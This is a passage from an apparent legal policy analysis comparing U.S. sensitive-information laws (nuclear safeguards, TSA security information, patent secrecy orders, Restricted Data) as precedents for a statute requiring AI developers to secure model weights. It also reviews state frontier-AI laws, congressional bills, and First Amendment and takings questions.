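Airlines and airports must protect Sensitive Security Information (SSI), which includes their security programs, the government's security directives to them and the details of passenger screening. Section 114(r) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code authorizes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to restrict disclosure of information "obtained or developed" in carrying out security under the transport security laws. The TSA must first decide that disclosure would harm transportation security, invade someone's privacy or reveal confidential business information. A parallel provision, *Sensitive security information*, gives the Transportation Department a similar power.

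The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons* (2016) applies the TSA's rule to airport operators, aircraft operators, the freight companies known as indirect air carriers, operators of regulated ships and ports, and anyone who has access to SSI, among others. Covered parties must take reasonable steps to safeguard the information, disclose it only to people with a need to know, and promptly tell the government if it reaches anyone else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) also has sections on marking and destroying it. A violation can bring an order to correct the problem or a civil penalty, whose size depends on who committed the violation. Companies receive no compensation for protecting SSI.

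Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) came from a similar program for chemical sites, which Congress first authorized in 2006. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report this to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department judged the site high-risk, the company had to assess the site's weaknesses and write a security plan. The assessment and the plan were CVI, so the company had to mark them, store them securely and show them only to trained people who needed them. Violations could bring civil penalties, and the program paid no compensation.

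Congress let the chemical program's authority expire on July 28, 2023, and had not renewed it by early 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, said it could no longer enforce the rules, though the text on CVI remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Disclosing a site's weak points was still as dangerous as before, but a company that kept its old assessment secure was probably doing so out of prudence or because of some other legal duty.

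### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Patent and Trademark Office normally publishes the inventions described in patent applications, but 35 U.S.C. 181 allows it to order an inventor to keep an invention secret. The office shows applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated defense agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must issue the order and withhold the patent.

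The government does not need to have funded the invention or own any part of it. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. More than 5,000 orders were in force in 2020. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent. Anyone who knows about the order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

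Under 35 U.S.C. 183, an inventor whose patent the government withholds under one of these orders can claim compensation for the damage the order caused, such as the lost chance to sell or license the invention, and for any use the government made of it. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the inventor can sue. Proving the damage may be difficult because a secret invention has no sales record.

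A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, so the law is of limited use for controlling model weights, which companies already protect as trade secrets. A patent application for Heron would describe a training method or the model's design, and the company would have no reason to include the weights.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest in controlling what private people know. It defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material that can fuel them, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If a physicist with no government connection worked out a new bomb design, it would meet the definition as soon as it existed.

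The government narrows this broad category by declassifying parts of it. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to determine from time to time which data can be published "without undue risk" to national security, and to declassify those data. This is why textbooks can explain how reactors work.

Officials have rarely applied the law to purely private information. In the only publicly known case, the Energy Department announced in June 2001 that it had classified information about a laser method of enriching uranium, which the Australian company Silex Systems had developed privately. The department's rules at the time reserved classification of private information for extraordinary circumstances.

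People who work with Restricted Data generally need security clearances and approved facilities. The criminal penalties apply to everyone. Under section 225 of the Act, a person who acquires Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can face life in prison or a fine of up to $100,000, according to the U.S. Code. For poor security, the Energy Department can impose civil fines of up to $187,668 on its contractors and subcontractors under its rules on classified information, but those rules do not cover a company that has no agreement with the department.

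The Act offers awards or compensation to some inventors who lose patent rights in nuclear inventions, but it gives no general right to payment to someone whose information is merely classified.

### How the six laws compare

The table gives the maximum penalties for the violations described above.

| Information | What triggers control | Whom the law binds | Main duties | Penalties | Compensation |
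|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards information | Details of a nuclear licensee's or applicant's security, if disclosure would make theft or sabotage significantly more likely | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | Background checks, locked storage, isolated computers | $372,240 per violation, per day; two years in prison, or 20 with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | None |
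| UCNI | Government information about nuclear defense programs that meets a similar test | Anyone who has, needs or seeks access | Need-to-know access, locked storage, encryption | $337,966 per violation; the same prison terms | None |
| SSI | Transport security information whose disclosure the TSA decides would be harmful | Regulated transport companies and others with access | Reasonable safeguards, need-to-know access, reporting of leaks | Civil penalties that vary by violator | None |
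| CVI | Security assessments and plans for high-risk chemical sites | Site operators and others with access | Training, marking, secure storage | Civil penalties, unenforceable after the program lapsed in July 2023 | None |
| Inventions under secrecy orders | A defense agency's conclusion that publication would harm national security | The applicant and anyone who knows of the order | Secrecy; no foreign patent filing without permission | Loss of patent rights; two years in prison and $10,000 | For damage from the order and for government use |
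| Restricted Data | The subject: nuclear weapons, nuclear material and its use for energy | Everyone | Clearances and approved facilities | Life in prison for acquiring it with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Limited awards for some inventors |

### Regulation of the activity comes first

In most of these cases, Congress controlled information as part of regulating something dangerous. Nuclear plants needed licenses before the safeguards law existed, and airlines had to run government-approved security programs. The chemical security program required high-risk sites to write security plans and also controlled the information in them. UCNI concerns the government's own weapons work. Even the rule that makes nuclear data secret from the moment it is created came from a 1946 act that also put the production of nuclear material under government control.

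This arrangement has practical advantages. A regulator that licenses a plant already knows who runs it and roughly what documents it must have. Its inspectors can check the safe, and it can suspend the license of a company that ignores a fine. AI has no such regulator. Alder needs no federal license to train a model, and officials may not know that Heron's successor exists.

The government can control a company's information without licensing the company, however. The penalties for disclosing safeguards information apply to any person, "whether or not a licensee", and the definition of Restricted Data can cover a physicist's work even if the physicist has never dealt with the government. Patent secrecy orders can apply to anyone who files a patent application, whether or not the government regulates their business. A law on model weights could therefore bind AI companies without licensing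 them, but an agency would still have to find out which companies had weights worth protecting.

The legal restrictions on companies that create sensitive information have little to do with whether it is CUI. The CUI Registry has categories for safeguards information, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, Sensitive Security Information, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information and patent secrecy orders, but these categories govern how federal agencies handle the information in government hands. Restricted Data is classified, so it cannot be CUI.

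When a nuclear plant sends its security plan to the NRC, the commission's copy can be CUI. People could argue about whether the plant's own copy is CUI too, since the plant wrote the plan partly to satisfy the government. The answer makes almost no difference to the plant, because section 2167 and the NRC's rules have required it to protect that copy since long before Executive Order 13556. If the president abolished the CUI program, the NRC would have to change its markings, but the plant would still have to protect its plan.

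The FAR Council's proposed purchasing rule has an exception for laws that specifically require a contractor to protect information, and safeguards information also appears to fit it. If it does, the CUI terms in a contract would only add to a duty the company already had.

### Which precedent fits model weights best?

The safeguards law is the best precedent for binding a company like Alder. It covers information that a private company creates for its own business, applies whether or not an agency has a copy, and penalizes poor protection without making the information classified. Its test for harm also concerns theft, which is the main danger for closed weights.

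If Congress replaced "nuclear material" in section 2167 with "model weights" and changed little else, however, the law would protect information about guarding the weights but not the weights themselves. The current law likewise covers plans for guarding uranium, not the uranium. The new version would cover Alder's network diagrams, its guards' schedules and the list of engineers who can open Heron, which deserve protection because they would be very useful to a thief.

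The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate rules for nuclear material. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes them as protecting against set threats of sabotage and of "theft or diversion" of the material. They cover the security force, its training, its response to an attack and its contingency plans. A similar approach to weights would measure Alder's security by whether it could stop a particular kind of attacker, much as RAND's security levels do. The comparison fails in one important way, because an inventory can reveal missing uranium but not the theft of a copy of Heron, which leaves the original in place.

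The NRC's document proposes loosening the rules by replacing many detailed requirements with broader performance goals. It would also change the handling of safeguards information. The commission estimates that the full proposal, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Detailed rules are expensive even in an industry where reactor designs may stay in use for decades. Such rules would probably become outdated sooner for AI companies, which change their models and computers far more often.

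Transport and chemical security information share this weakness as precedents, because they mostly describe a hazard or the defenses around it. A model that looks for weapons in airport baggage scans might be an exception. The TSA's rule on Sensitive Security Information (SSI) covers performance specifications and test data for some screening equipment, and someone with the model's weights could work out what it tends to miss. Those weights might qualify as SSI, but the weights of Heron, which answers questions for the public, would not.

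A company also uses weights differently from a security plan. A few dozen guards and managers may need the plan, so the plant can keep it on an isolated computer with little disruption. Alder needs to run Heron's weights all day to answer outside customers. The NRC's ban on connected computers, if applied literally to weights, might stop Alder from selling access to Heron over the internet. Alder could keep the weights on an inner network and let only questions and answers pass through, but a regulator would have to decide whether that was isolated enough.

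Restricted Data is closer to model weights in subject matter, since it can include the dangerous knowledge itself. A bomb design helps someone build a bomb, much as the weights of a model skilled at hacking help someone attack computers. Some weights might contain Restricted Data, if a person could extract a secret nuclear weapon design from them. The Atomic Energy Act could then apply to that model under existing law, no matter who trained it.

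For most models, however, the Act would control far too much. It covers a subject, so it can restrict a scientist who discovers the same fact independently. Protecting Heron doesn't require restricting competitors that train their own models, since they end up with different weights and take nothing from Alder, or researchers who publish work about how models learn. A law that covered only particular files could leave both groups unrestricted. Treating weights as Restricted Data would also bring all the burdens of classification.

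UCNI is a poor model for coverage because the Energy Department's rule, like the CUI program, requires a government connection. UCNI's enforcement powers are more useful. A company that stores valuable weights on a badly protected server may break no disclosure rule until someone steals them, and a fine cannot bring the copy back. An order to fix the server before the theft would do much more good. The UCNI statute also lets officials compare the danger with what it would be if the information had never been available. A similar comparison for weights could consider any open-weight models as capable as Heron.

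Patent secrecy orders are most useful as a precedent on compensation. An inventor under such an order may lose almost all of the invention's commercial value, which helps explain why Congress provided for payment. The operator of a nuclear plant under the safeguards law can keep selling electricity, and it pays for its own locks and background checks. If a law only required Alder to guard Heron's weights, Alder would be in much the same position as the plant operator. If the law also stopped Alder from selling access to Heron, Alder would be closer to the inventor's position and would have a much stronger case for payment.

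## What would a statute on model weights need, and would it survive in court?

No federal statute requires an AI company to secure weights that it trained for its own customers. Illinois, California and New York have passed laws that cover the most capable models and touch on weight security. Members of Congress have also proposed several bills, but most are about testing or blocking dangerous models rather than preventing theft.

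### What the states require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law on July 6, 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If Heron and its developer, the hypothetical company Alder, passed those thresholds, the Act would apply even if no agency had seen the weights.

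From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. Under section 10(a)(7), the framework must describe the company's practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. (Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, dates this duty to January 1, 2027, when the Act as a whole takes effect, but section 10(a) gives the later date.)

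The Act sets no minimum level of security, so Alder could promise to keep Heron on a few closely watched machines or promise much less. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, so a good public standard for weight security would at least make a weak promise easier to spot.

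The Act does not define "unreleased", which could cause trouble. Once Alder sells access to Heron, it could argue that it has released the model, since another part of the Act refers to "the release date of the frontier model". But section 10(a)(7) refers to the weights, which Alder has not released to anyone. The second reading makes far more sense, because under the first, Alder's duty would end when Heron went on sale, even though the weights would still be just as useful to a thief.

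Illinois goes further than the other two states on inspection. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. An auditor with no financial interest in the company must check its compliance every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

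Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to face them, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

The Act is weakest on reporting. A developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If spies copied Heron and used it quietly, Alder would not have to report it. The FAR Council's proposed purchasing rule is stricter, because it counts the break-in itself as an incident.

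Illinois partly solves the problem of finding out who has weights worth protecting. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops or operates a frontier model there. It must also send the agency regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Officials might learn from those summaries that Heron's unreleased successor exists.

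California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same requirement on unreleased weights and the same narrow definition of a reportable theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California and Illinois laws and New York's amended RAISE Act as sharing one template. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days.

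CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international rules for frontier AI and found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights. Legislators seem to agree that companies should guard their weights, but the three state laws let each company decide how well.

These laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order from President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and several proposals in Congress would override parts of them.

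### What Congress is considering

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to the most powerful models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer had complained in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the administration's voluntary testing "lacks real teeth".

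The review that Mills describes would measure a model's capabilities but not its developer's security. If "full access" meant handing over the weights, the bill would give the government a copy that could be CUI, but the company's original would be no better protected. None of the federal AI bills in Mills's September survey had reached a floor vote.

The AI company Anthropic has written its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only if the department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

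Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The events of June support this argument, because the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter without asking any court. Critics also object that the independent evaluators would need no license. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An evaluator who inspected a company's servers would have the same incentive to be lenient.

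The provisions that Stanciuc describes concern blocking models, evaluating them and overriding state laws, not securing weights. The proposals behind the draft do cover security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should protect their whole development environment from threats inside and outside the company, test their defenses regularly and share details with a designated agency on request. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft puts those proposals into legislative language but leaves out some of what the company wants (statement in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

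The draft is still a discussion text, and by October 20 Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The leaked version would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This matters for weights because the Illinois duty to secure them works through a document that the company must publish. If Congress overrode the disclosure rules without adding a security duty, weights could have less legal protection than they have now. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws. That draft would put a "duty of care" on AI companies, which a court might read to include reasonable security, though probably only after a theft.

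Other proposals touch on weights more lightly:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- The same pair's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security measures that protect model weights, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Congress would learn how good the labs' security is, but no lab would have to improve it.
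- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If someone had already stolen the weights, the company could obey at once and the thief's copy would keep running.

### Which weights, and from when?

A federal drafter would first have to say which weights the law covers. A threshold based on training computation is easy to apply but only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Illinois makes its threshold harder to evade by counting later fine-tuning along with the original training run. Even so, a company can train a small model on a large model's answers and reproduce some of the large model's skills with much less computation.

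Naming particular models is quicker, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. But officials can name only the models they know about, and a company may not have disclosed its best one.

Tests of what a model can do are the best guide to its danger, but they come late. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, and one from the last week may be nearly as capable as the final model. If Alder's duty to protect its weights began only after an official test, the company could leave its checkpoints on a badly protected server until then.

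These methods work better together. The duty could begin when a company starts a training run that it expects to pass a computing threshold, and later test results could determine whether the model needs stricter protection or none. Illinois already counts a company as a frontier developer once it "initiates the training" of a covered model. The duty should end if the company publishes the weights, and it could be relaxed once an open-weight model is just as capable.

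### The security standard and how to enforce it

Congress could name the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop, as the rules for guarding nuclear material do, rather than write a detailed checklist. A company might need to protect an office assistant only from ordinary criminals, but a model exceptionally good at hacking from a foreign intelligence service. An agency could then turn those goals into requirements and update them as attacks change, perhaps using the guidance Congress has told the NSA to write.

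The strictest tier would be expensive and would slow research, so it should cover few models. A start-up that trains a medium-sized model for accountants should not need defenses designed to stop a thousand government hackers. But a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois could miss a small company whose model is capable enough to attract spies.

The statute should require a report whenever someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, even if no one has been injured, because reports are meant to give early warning. It would also need to keep the reports confidential, since an account of one break-in would help the next intruder. Illinois exempts such reports from its public records law. If a federal statute required agencies to protect them, the government's copies could be CUI, and the CUI program handles that kind of material well.

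As well as fining companies, a regulator would need to be able to order them to fix security weaknesses before a theft, as the secretary of energy can for unclassified nuclear information. It would also need inspectors who can test a company's defenses by attacking them, because Alder might pass an audit that compares its practices with its own promises even if a competent spy could still take the weights.

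### Open-weight models, foreign staff and researchers

A duty to secure weights makes no sense for an open-weight model once it is public. Before release, the developer might still have to secure the weights, because a model can turn out to be too dangerous to publish. The law should say that a company does not breach the duty by deciding to publish. Without that clause, a security rule could become a ban on open-weight models that Congress never debated.

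The June letter to Anthropic excluded people by nationality. A statute could instead require background checks for anyone who can copy the weights. This would also flag some American employees with debts or undisclosed ties to a foreign intelligence service. Background checks can also produce wrong results, and a lab that relies on engineers from many countries would want time limits on them.

A statute limited to particular files would not affect most researchers, but it would have to let outside testers work on closed models. The simplest way is to allow access under the developer's control and apply the same security rules to any copy taken off-site.

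### Where to put the duty

Congress could write all this into law in three ways.

A statute could extend the definition of CUI to cover private weights. This might save some work because agencies and contractors already know the markings and the security standard. But the CUI regulation binds private organizations only through agreements, so Congress would still have to add a separate duty. Extending the definition would also apply rules that suit weights badly, including a preference for sharing and a normal level of protection that is too low for the most capable models. Every CUI designation needs a responsible agency, and no agency is an obvious candidate for a model that Alder has shown to nobody.

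A second option is to create a new class of protected information, as Congress did for security plans at nuclear plants. The duty would then apply to whoever held the weights, including a cloud company that stored Heron, a customer that ran a copy, and perhaps someone who knowingly received a stolen one. That broad reach is useful, but it would also bind a researcher who wants to publish the information, so this option is the most likely of the three to raise First Amendment problems.

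The state laws take a third approach and regulate the developer without labeling the information. Officials then know whom to inspect, and the company knows that its duty covers checkpoints as well as finished models. The weakness is that copies of the weights can end up on systems the developer doesn't control. If Alder rented servers from a cloud company with poor security and someone stole the weights from those servers, a law that mentioned only developers might not cover the cloud company.

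The third approach seems best, provided that the law also covers companies that host weights for a developer. Congress could add a short section on how federal agencies must protect any weights they receive. That section would serve as an authorizing law for a CUI category, so the government's copies would be CUI and Alder's original would have separate protection. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act similarly covers companies that develop, store or host a model, but only for AI that the Defense Department acquires.

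### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

A company or researcher challenging the statute would probably begin with free speech. Courts are most hostile to a "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterward. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the source code or the paper describing it, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that source code, like the paper, was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, but stressed that it was not holding all software to be expressive.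 *Bernstein* is not binding, because the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before they did.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) carries more legal weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

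Both courts had in mind programmers who read and write source code, but nobody reads a trillion weights to learn what another engineer thinks. Weights are closer to object code, and a judge could accept *Junger* in full and still conclude that they are a machine part. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a related point about model outputs. When a chatbot names its favorite Beatle, it may give an opinion that everyone at the company rejects, so the output is hard to understand as one person communicating with another. The essay does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection.

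Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite. It says that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves, though it acknowledges that the claim is contestable. If so, a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because publishing weights gives other researchers something to study, alter and argue about. It is much weaker for weights that a company intends to keep private.

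Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections because the answer is unclear. This is sensible advice for a drafter, since the protections are a small burden compared with losing the whole statute. They might follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a censor to decide quickly, to go to court rather than leave that to the filmmaker, and to prove that the film is unprotected.

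The court hearing in Anthropic's draft looks better under *Freedman* than its critics allow. Making the Commerce Department prove its case to a judge would slow the department down, but would also help a restriction on publishing weights survive in court. A drafter could keep the hearing and lower the level of danger the department had to prove, or let the department briefly pause publication while the court considered the case.

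### Could the government ban publication?

The government's best precedent for an outright ban is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, a far worse outcome than wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom to publish.

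A government lawyer would argue that the same reasoning applies to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Punishing the developer after publication would not bring the copies back, and the weights add nothing to public debate that a written description of the danger could not. If a judge could stop a magazine article, which is plainly speech, the government should have an easier case for stopping the release of a file of numbers.

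A lawyer for the developer could answer that *The Progressive* never became a solid precedent, because the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on the ban. Other people had published similar information within months, and the magazine went on to print the article. The statute in that case also covered a single subject whose danger nobody disputed. An AI model can write poetry, correct homework and write computer code, so a ban on its weights would block many harmless uses along with the dangerous one. And if a Chinese developer had already published a model of similar ability, the ban would achieve very little.

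Whether a ban survived in court would depend heavily on the evidence. A ban on publishing one model that tests had shown could cause mass deaths might well survive, especially if the ban were temporary. A ban on publishing every model above a computing threshold would be much harder to defend, because the threshold doesn't measure what a particular model can do.

A duty to secure closed weights is different because it would not stop Alder, which wants to keep Heron secret, from saying anything. Even if weights were speech, Alder would still be free to publish them. The government could compare the duty to rules on bank vaults, which apply regardless of what anyone thinks or says.

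The best argument against the duty is that it could work as a ban on open-weight models. If the statute bound everyone who possessed covered weights and made no exception for publication, a university that posted its model would break the law by failing to secure it. Small developers might also give up on open-weight models if they could not afford the required security during training. A clear exception for publication would resolve the first objection, and lower requirements for less dangerous models would resolve much of the second. With both provisions, the duty would probably survive in court.

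Rules that require companies to publish information are somewhat more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than rules that require them to secure their model weights, because the amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. A company might object to publishing its security framework, which Illinois will require. The state can reply that the document is factual and that the company may redact anything that would endanger its trade secrets or security. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring companies to submit their security plans to a regulator confidentially.

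### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when reviewing competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

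The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that a company had marked as a trade secret, so using or disclosing it could be a taking. In 1978 Congress amended the statute to specify when the agency could use and disclose data. A company that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

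A duty to guard weights takes nothing from Alder in this sense, because the company keeps its secret and better security helps protect it. Alder could object to the cost, but companies regularly pay for safety measures the law requires, and courts rarely treat such costs as a taking.

Compulsory testing is a closer question. Suppose Congress passed a law like the American AI Security Act, and the NSA demanded a copy of Heron. If the agency tested the copy, kept its contents secret and then deleted it, Alder would lose very little. If the agency gave the weights to a competitor, or an official accidentally posted them online, the secret could lose most of its value.

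The government would argue from *Monsanto* that Alder knew the terms and chose to release a model anyway. Congress could strengthen this argument by stating in advance exactly who might receive the weights. Alder would respond with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. The Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. Alder would argue that selling access to Heron is likewise not a special benefit. The government would compare a model that can attack a water system to a dangerous pesticide, and for the most capable models it would probably have the stronger argument.

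A ban on selling access to Heron would raise the largest claim for compensation, because Alder might lose nearly all of the model's value. If the government paid nothing, a temporary ban to deal with a proven danger would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Congress could also provide for compensation in the statute, as it did for inventors under patent secrecy orders, so that a dispute about money would not delay the restriction.

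For testing, the law could avoid the problem more cheaply by requiring Alder to let federal testers examine Heron on Alder's own machines, with Alder's staff watching. The government would then never hold a copy.
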